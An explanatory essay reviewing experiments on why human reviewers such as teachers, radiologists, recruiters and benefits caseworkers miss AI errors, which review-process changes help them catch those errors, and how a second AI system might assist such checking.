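In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers the evidence they needed to spot a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, next to a list that labelled each of its five answers correct or incorrect. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers attributed the 5 at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system, then asked the teacher what mark the work deserved.

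A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. Teachers' final marks were 1.39 points away on average when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects and counties, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points. Their headline figure, a 22 per cent larger gap, comes from this adjusted estimate; the raw averages differ by about 14 per cent. In the lenient version, the average distances were 1.94 points for the colleague and 1.82 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

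When a mark was three points too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it left about 46 per cent of the error in place, even though the answer was almost spelled out in front of them. Teachers who thought an AI had given it left about 53 per cent, so most of the remaining error was not due to the AI label. Teachers left larger errors in place when the mark was too lenient, whichever label it carried, but the AI label had no detectable effect there.

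Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". A statistical analysis in the paper attributes 73 per cent of the label's effect to the grader's perceived ability and 47 per cent to its perceived responsibility. The shares overlap because the researchers analysed each factor separately. This explanation is less certain than the deference itself, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which makes it hard to see how a higher opinion of the AI could have produced the deference. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

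The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but no detectable effect on those who were older, less qualified or less confident. Some of these differences are too uncertain to rely on. Even so, the results don't support the idea that an office can solve the problem by choosing reviewers who are comfortable with computers.

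### The cost of making a correction

Approving an output usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing reasons or finding the right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand and planted errors in them. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one.

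Reviewers who had to type accepted more wrong figures than those who only marked errors, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was therefore no worse, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent, and that difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Both effects would follow if the extra work made people object only when they felt surer.

Four of the seven figures that counted towards the accuracy score were wrong, a far higher share than most offices would tolerate. When the machine is usually right, overall accuracy depends more on reviewers leaving correct outputs alone. An awkward correction screen might therefore raise accuracy by discouraging changes, while also letting more of the machine's errors stand. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement, even though the people whose cases the machine got wrong would be worse off.

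Lack of effort did not fully explain the missed errors. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, possibly because it was small or because people were already trying. Performance depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required applying the reporting rules, even though every screen showed a summary of those rules. Some apparent deference to a machine is probably a failure to understand the rule.

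A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but the task contained so many planted errors that they were still more accurate overall. The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, expecting early impressions to last, but this had no effect on later answers.

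### Anchors and stereotypes

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first suggestion one hears. It may explain why the Greek teachers left so much of a colleague's error in place, and it can affect reviewers even if they don't trust the machine.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examined how people respond to biased AI recommendations in recruitment. The study involved 528 people, 16 occupations and a simulated AI that favoured candidates of some races over others. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview, with a recommendation next to each name on whether to interview the candidate (Norton, 2026, *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations, but followed the AI's racial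 preference up to 90 per cent of the time when they did. In some conditions where the bias was severe, even people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant changed their choices by nearly 50 percentage points.

According to Norton, the researchers concluded that biased advice changed what people thought a qualified candidate looked like. A simpler possibility is that participants, who had less than a minute for each CV, followed the recommendation in close calls without changing their idea of a good candidate. In either case, each shortlist might be defensible on its own and the discrimination would show only in the totals, so a supervisor who audited the shortlists one at a time could approve them all.

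Reviewers who show no racial preference on their own can pick one up from a machine, but they may also bring their own prejudices, which affect which of the machine's errors they notice. In two experiments about teachers' job performance, participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, showing no sign of automation bias. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype is called *selective adherence*.

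Selective adherence is a serious problem for review because it makes the reviewer's mistakes coincide with the machine's. If a model learned from past decisions that a certain group performs badly, and the reviewer partly believes the same, she will correct the errors that surprise her and approve the ones that harm that group, though her average catch rate might still look respectable.

### Does expertise protect?

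Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong outputs, but they still often are. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested category, which was sometimes wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 per cent correctly when it was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

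Those figures compare good advice with bad, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done with no advice. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated reading experiments like this as a signal that needs further testing. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the unchanged result among the very experienced readers may be due to chance.

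In both experiments, the AI showed the reader a suggestion. Expertise may protect less well when the system fails to raise an alert. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

An expert who can resist a single bad suggestion may still fail to notice that the whole system is wrong. In the first of two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70 per cent recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so the physicians had the evidence they needed to discover that the classification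 was worthless.

The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They afterwards rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Their own choices helped to hide the truth. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others:

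0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%

0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% ≈ 48%

A physician who only noticed which group did better would think the AI had been right. She would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to discover the error, but on average only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated. Caseworkers in a benefits office can make the same mistake if they refuse nearly everyone the system flags, because they seldom see what happens when they pay a flagged claimant.

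In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still accepted the false classification of some patients as "highly sensitive" and gave the drug to that group more often. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for that group and 47.2 for the other, though the correct rating for both was zero.

The physicians had some reason to defer to the AI. The disease was invented, so they had no prior knowledge of it, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers admit that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible caution. The word "AI" may not have mattered much, since members of the public behaved the same way in an earlier version of the study that did not attribute the classification to AI. But the physicians'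 ratings are harder to excuse than their prescriptions, because a doctor who follows a protocol can still report accurately how her patients fared.

In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was reliable did not follow its classification significantly more than those who doubted it. This conflicts with Beck's result, where attitude was the best predictor, but agrees with the hiring study, where people followed an AI they rated poorly. Beck's participants could check each figure against a table, so sceptics could act on their doubts. The physicians had to work out the contrary evidence from dozens of outcomes, and the recruiters had very little time. This might explain the difference, but no experiment has tested it directly.

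### When agreeing is safer

A reviewer may also approve an output she doubts because disagreeing could be riskier for her. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a particular legal risk for doctors, drawing on experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the main experiment, which had more than 1,300 participants.

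In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Researchers varied what jurors learned about AI and counted how many sided with the patient.

| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Her legal position was perhaps slightly better when the AI had made that mistake too, but much worse when the AI had caught it. In a second case, involving a fatal lung cancer that the AI had detected, 79 per cent of jurors sided with the patient. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

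These figures give a cautious radiologist a reason to accept the machine's alarms in particular. If she overrules an alarm and is wrong, there is a record that she was warned. The burden of accepting a false alarm and ordering another scan falls mostly on the patient, as anxiety and discomfort. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, fears that this kind of "defensive medicine" will increase. His colleague Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

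The experiments measured the opinions of mock jurors and did not test whether doctors change their diagnoses in response. The jurors also considered only cases where the radiologist had been wrong. Doctors who rightly overrule a machine seldom end up in court, so they get little visible legal credit for it. An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, reported in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, is consistent with these findings. It suggests that doctors who follow AI advice to use a nonstandard treatment probably face less legal risk than many people think.

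How likely jurors are to blame a doctor for disagreeing with an AI depends partly on how the doctor worked. In the follow-up that Penn State describes, 282 mock jurors considered the brain bleed case again, in two versions. In both, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. When she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care. When she had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53 per cent did.

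A benefits caseworker's employer can create an incentive similar to the threat of a malpractice jury. If managers investigate every fraudulent payment she made against the system's advice, but never investigate the refusals she confirmed, she will soon learn that wrongly confirming a refusal is safer for her than wrongly overriding one.

### People who ignore good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, in which people discount a machine's advice even when it performs better than people do, especially after they see it make a mistake. Unlike the pilots who shut down the wrong engine, the radiologists in Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment gave the algorithm too little weight.

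Much of the conflict between findings of automation bias and algorithm aversion comes from what researchers measure. Experiments on automation bias usually measure how often people follow the machine when it is wrong. Experiments on aversion usually test whether people would have done better across all cases by following it more. The same reviewer can approve many wrong outputs and still do worse overall than if they had followed the machine more often.

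Suppose a reviewer's first impression differs from the machine's output in 100 cases, and the machine is right in 80 of them. She cannot tell which 80, so she accepts the machine's output at random in 60 per cent of the cases.

| | Machine right (80 cases) | Machine wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| She gives way | 48 | 12 |
| She keeps her own view | 32 | 8 |

The reviewer trusts the machine too little on average but still approves most of its mistakes, so her decisions show evidence of both aversion and automation bias. She rejected good advice 32 times and made 56 correct decisions, when constant agreement would have given her 80. She also accepted 12 of the machine's 20 errors.

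Because the reviewer cannot tell the 20 wrong outputs from the 80 correct ones, she can approve fewer wrong outputs only by rejecting more correct ones, and vice versa. An approved error therefore does not by itself prove automation bias. A perfectly rational reviewer with no other evidence would follow this machine every time and catch none of its errors. For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues call it bias only when the person had access to evidence that contradicted the machine.

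The causes described above determine whether the reviewer uses such evidence. She may not look because looking takes effort, or she may look and defer to the label. She may examine only the outputs that surprise her, or see the error and decide that correcting it is too risky. Each of these can lead her to approve a wrong output without raising her general opinion of the machine. This is how the Greek teachers could doubt that AI should grade at all and still let its harsh marks stand.

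*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, supports treating automation bias and algorithm aversion separately. The military group was less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated views of AI. But the researchers conclude that the two faults may work through different mechanisms, and that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

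## Which changes to the review process help reviewers catch errors?

A change to the review process is better if it helps reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones than if it only makes them more suspicious. Reviewers who are only more suspicious tend to catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs. To distinguish the two effects, experiments need to measure how people respond to good advice under the same change, as well as how often they accept bad advice.

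### Judging first

A caseworker who has already decided to pay a claim has a reason to look again when she sees a recommendation to refuse it. If she sees the recommendation first, she may never form a conflicting opinion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made the original case for cognitive forcing with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. In their experiment, 199 US adults looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

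When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once removed the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people in the three forcing conditions. People with no AI got 49 per cent of those meals right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Having people judge first did not work significantly better than having them wait or click.

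Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57 per cent against 56). Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. That drop could be noise, but if it is real, forcing mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another, and would have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been more accurate. People also tended to do better on meals where the advice was wrong when they liked and trusted the system less, so an office that lets its staff choose the screen they like best may end up with the least effective one.

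Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judging first with a system that got steadily worse. The participants, 30 qualified doctors and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI. The researchers told them it had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and 0 per cent of the next three sets of ten. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had malfunctioned.

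Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording alone, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of errors that participants caught. Those who judged first caught 52 per cent and those who saw the recommendation first caught 65 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

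That gap amounts to one and a quarter recordings per person, with 24 people in each group, which is too little to conclude that judging first does harm. The unaided accuracy of those who judged first stayed about the same throughout, so they could still hear what they needed to. Judging first also produced disagreements with the machine, as intended, but participants too often gave up a correct answer when the machine's answer differed. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and the researchers suspect that the advertised 96 per cent led them to doubt themselves instead of the system.

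Few of them realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline in its reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The experiment has several limits. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so it is impossible to separate their effect from that of the wrong recommendations. The participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems drop from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. Almost half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results.

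Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation worked much better in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). The trial randomised 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale, each from four options. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed tasks. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and emphasised calling on students at random.

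When the AI's recommendation was misleading, trainees who judged first chose both the right plan and the right rationale 53.5 per cent of the time, against 37.3 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was good, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 per cent respectively. An office would want roughly this result, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss when the advice is good. On misleading items, the trainees who judged first also did about as well as a third group who had no AI, which suggests that judging first prevented most of the harm.

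The two trials may have had different results because their participants had different kinds of evidence to check. A trainee who doubted the recommendation could reread the scenario and find the sentence that contradicted it, but someone listening for a heart murmur has little specific evidence to cite. This is a guess, since the trials also differed in many other ways. For example, half of the recommendations in Yan's trial were misleading, and an expert panel judged what the right answers were. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites another failure, an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

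The order of work may matter less when the machine is very good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnostic discussion. Doctors who consulted it from the start averaged 85 per cent and those who worked alone first averaged 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, but the first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both groups beat the 75 per cent that doctors scored with conventional resources. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not measure how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

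In the study, doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced an analysis that was meant to be independent. An office that wants two separate judgements has to leave the reviewer's answer out of what it gives the AI, as well as hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer.

Judging first can also become a formality, because a caseworker can enter anything just to see the machine's answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a proposed protocol for accountants, warns that mandatory verification may become "ceremonial" or may make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

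### Explanations

Another common proposal is to have the machine show its reasoning so that the reviewer can see where it went wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible for this purpose.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. Without AI, they were 73.0 per cent accurate. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half also saw heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of a chest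 X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps' apparent benefit against biased predictions could be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point benefit, the top of the margin of error, would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

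The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density indicates a patient's age. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the wrong area was highlighted and work out what that meant about the model, which is a different skill from diagnosing pneumonia.

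Visual explanations may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. With visual explanations as well, it was 88.5 per cent, a further increase that was not statistically significant.

Written explanations carry an extra risk because they give the reviewer an argument for agreeing. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened early-stage innovations. Some had no AI help, some saw only an AI recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale for it. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19 per cent more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it favoured rejection.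 Evaluators who also saw the rationale relied on the AI more.

The rationales also changed which mistakes people made. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the research, reports that evaluators who saw rationales advanced fewer ideas that experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that experts would have advanced. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations with explanations led to worse decisions than recommendations without them. It is less clear whether explained recommendations were still better than no AI, because the team's 2025 analysis found that both groups with AI outperformed unaided evaluators, while Okoone reports that the rationales removed the improvement.

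An explanation helps when it makes an error easy to see. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Suppose a system recommends refusing a benefit claim. If the explanation is "March payslip shows £900; claimant declared £600", with a link to the payslip, the caseworker can check it in seconds. If it is "income pattern inconsistent with declared circumstances", she has to reconstruct the whole calculation to check it. She will probably either do that, in which case the explanation has saved her no work, or take its fluency as a sign that the system is reliable.

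Even the first explanation can help reviewers find errors only in what it mentions. A caseworker who checks only the payslip will not learn that the job has since ended.

### Training

The effect of teaching reviewers about the weaknesses of AI is hard to measure, though such a course seems an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each physician worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive error-free suggestions and the others to receive suggestions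 with serious errors inserted. About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training does not fully protect physicians from bad advice. It cannot show how much the training helped, because every physician had received it. To find out, the researchers would have needed four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either good or flawed suggestions. They could then have measured the benefit of training by how much less the errors lowered trained physicians' performance than untrained physicians' performance. Comparing the two groups with good suggestions would also show whether training had simply made physicians reject more suggestions, good or bad.

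*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limitations with practice on an AI chatbot. The paper notes that automation bias has been little evaluated at that stage of training. Such practice might teach students more about when to check the AI's answers than a lecture alone, particularly if they later find out which answers were wrong.

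### Warnings about particular cases

A reviewer with limited time needs to know which outputs to examine closely. Showing her the machine's confidence does not always help. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only its explanation. Agarwal's fact-checkers also gained very little from seeing GPT-4o's probability for the cases passed to them.

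A more recent trial had better results with warnings from other AI models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three AI models of different families.

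Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, because the traffic light directed their attention to specific cases instead of calling for more care everywhere. But they received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the trial cannot show which of the two helped. The benchmark figure alone might even have done harm, since the heart-sound experiment suggests that people can keep relying on a failing system when its advertised accuracy is high. The main result is also an overall score, which does not distinguish catching more errors from reasoning better about correct recommendations.

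The warning also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they were trained on much the same data as the first model, they may make the same mistake and show a green light beside the recommendation. A physician who would otherwise have doubted the recommendation might then approve it.

People may also need different kinds of help. Buçinca and colleagues measured their participants' "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped everyone identify the ingredient to remove, but only people with a high need for cognition improved significantly on the full task of removing it and finding the best replacement. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes an experimental system that adapts its recommendations to the individual user. In tests with more than 1,000 people, this helped make their decisions more accurate.

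### Rewards and reasons

Paying reviewers for accuracy may not make them check more carefully. The small bonus in Beck's greenhouse gas experiment made no meaningful difference. Even a large bonus for overall accuracy could fail, because if the machine is wrong once in 20 decisions, a reviewer who approves everything is already 95 per cent accurate. She could spend hours looking for the errors and earn very little more.

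A scheme that rewards corrections separately would give her more reason to look. Suppose the office pays her r for each error she corrects and deducts p for each correct decision she spoils. If she thinks an output has probability q of being wrong, overturning it pays when

q·r > (1 − q)·p, or q > p/(p + r)

If the reward and the deduction are equal, she should overturn an output only when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the reward is nine times the deduction, she should overturn it whenever she sees more than a 10 per cent chance of error. The office can therefore choose the ratio to match the harm each kind of mistake does. It has to know the right answers to pay her, which in practice might mean paying for performance on seeded errors. She might then learn to spot the seeded errors instead of the real ones.

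Many offices could also ask reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine, which would make the effort more equal. If only disagreement requires a written justification, agreeing is easier, as it was for the participants in Beck's study who had to type corrections.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason does not guarantee that they think independently. Every trainee in Yan's trial had to choose a rationale as well as a plan. Those who saw a misleading recommendation first copied both its plan and its rationale 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent among those who judged the case before seeing it. The trial had no group without the rationale requirement, so it cannot show whether the requirement helped. But it suggests that reviewers should write their reason before reading the machine's explanation, and that the reason should refer to something in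 the file that the explanation does not mention.

### A second reviewer

If each of two reviewers misses 60 per cent of the machine's errors, you might expect both to miss only 36 per cent. This is true only if their misses are independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, uses a formula from research on software reliability to show what happens when they are not. Applied to two reviewers, where m₁ and m₂ are their chances of missing the error in a given case, it becomes

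P(both miss) = E[m₁]·E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

E is the average over all the wrong outputs. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the errors that are hard for one reviewer to catch are also hard for the other. Suppose half of the errors are easy to catch and each reviewer misses 30 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 90 per cent. Each reviewer still misses 60 per cent overall, but both miss 45 per cent. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

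The two reviewers will miss even more of the same errors if the second knows what the first decided. Ghanem similarly argues that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people checking an AI's exam grades wanted to exchange views with other reviewers. That may well improve the work, but reviewers should record their own judgements before they talk.

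The office also has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The following figures are for a hypothetical case in which a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. In this case, each reviewer catches 70 per cent of the easy errors and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct decisions, independently of the other.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
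|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 275 | 376 | 601 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 125 | 4 | 379 |

Letting either reviewer overturn the machine catches the most errors but leaves more mistakes overall than the 500 that would remain without review. Requiring both reviewers to agree to overturn it catches the fewest errors but leaves the fewest mistakes overall. This ranking reverses if leaving a machine error in place is more than about 2.5 times as bad as overturning a correct decision. An office that reviews only refusals of benefit might therefore let either reviewer grant the claim.

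Requiring agreement also takes much less work, because the second reviewer needs to see only the 390 decisions that the first wants to change. If she received only those files, she would know that each was a proposed change, so the office should mix in some others. The table probably makes this arrangement look better than it is. A correct decision that looks odd to one reviewer may look odd to both, in which case they would introduce more than four errors.

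### Matching the remedy to the evidence

Which changes help depends largely on the evidence the reviewer has. If the file contains facts that she can reread and compare with the machine's output, there is reasonable support for having her judge the case before she sees that output. An explanation that points to a particular document should help too. When the evidence is faint or hard to put into words, she may abandon a correct judgement as soon as the machine disagrees. A warning about the particular case then looks more useful, provided its source does not share the machine's weaknesses. There is much less support for the idea that general AI training, small bonuses for accuracy or fluent rationales protect against wrong outputs.

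Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether oversight works. The reviewer and the machine together should be more accurate than the machine alone, or at least no less accurate than the reviewer alone. Their participants did not meet the first standard when the AI was 90 per cent reliable, and did not meet the second in any later block. An office could test a change to its review process against both standards by running it on old cases with known answers, including plenty that the machine got right.

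None of these remedies gives a reviewer a good view of the whole system. She sees one file at a time, often under time pressure, and may mistake a gradual decline in the system's performance for a run of difficult cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, because they can track changes across thousands of patients. This tracking would reveal a sudden rise in the proportion of heart sounds that the system classifies as abnormal, even if doctors had accepted every result.

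## Can AI systems help people check decisions they could not check alone?

Reviewing a decision achieves little if the reviewer cannot follow the work behind it. Suppose a benefits system checks two years of bank records, containing 600 transactions, and concludes that a self-employed plumber earned £2,400 more than he declared. His benefit falls by 50p for every extra pound he earns, so by this calculation he owes £1,200. The caseworker has twenty minutes and no training in accounts. If she cannot tell a sound calculation from a faulty one, she will object to both equally often, and her catch rate h will equal her false-overturn rate f. The break-even rule, e·h > (1 − e)·f, then reduces to e > ½, which means her review makes decisions more accurate only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

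A second AI system might help the caseworker check the decision. Unlike an explanation from the system that made the decision, this help comes from a model whose job is to assist the person checking. Researchers call this approach *scalable oversight* or *amplified oversight*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses the second term because the first can also mean extending oversight to a large number of outputs. Most of the research concerns people who rate AI outputs so that developers can train or evaluate models, but they and the caseworker have the same difficulty checking outputs alone.

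### Why checking can be easier than doing the work

These methods rely on answers often being easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they could quickly check the answer 83 and 97 by multiplying them.

Machine-checked mathematical proof is the strongest case. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The proof may run to thousands of lines that the reviewer could never have written, but the program checks them mechanically, regardless of how persuasive they sound. The reviewer has to trust the axioms and the checker's small core, but hardly needs to trust the proof's author.

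She still has to check that the formal statement matches what she meant. Suppose the office wants a proof that its software pays a claim only if the declared income matches the payslip. A programmer writes this as "if the software pays, then declared income minus payslip income equals 0", and treats both incomes as natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 upwards. No natural number is negative, so Lean defines 600 − 900 as 0. The checker could accept a correct proof even if the software pays a claimant who declared £600 and earned £900, because the theorem is much weaker than the one the office wanted.

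Few parts of a benefits decision allow this kind of proof. No logical rule can establish, for example, whether a payslip is genuine. But in the plumber's case, too, an error can be easier to confirm than to find. Suppose the system has mistaken three transfers of £800 from his own savings for earnings. The caseworker might need a day to find them among 600 transactions, but only a minute to confirm the mistake once someone points them out.

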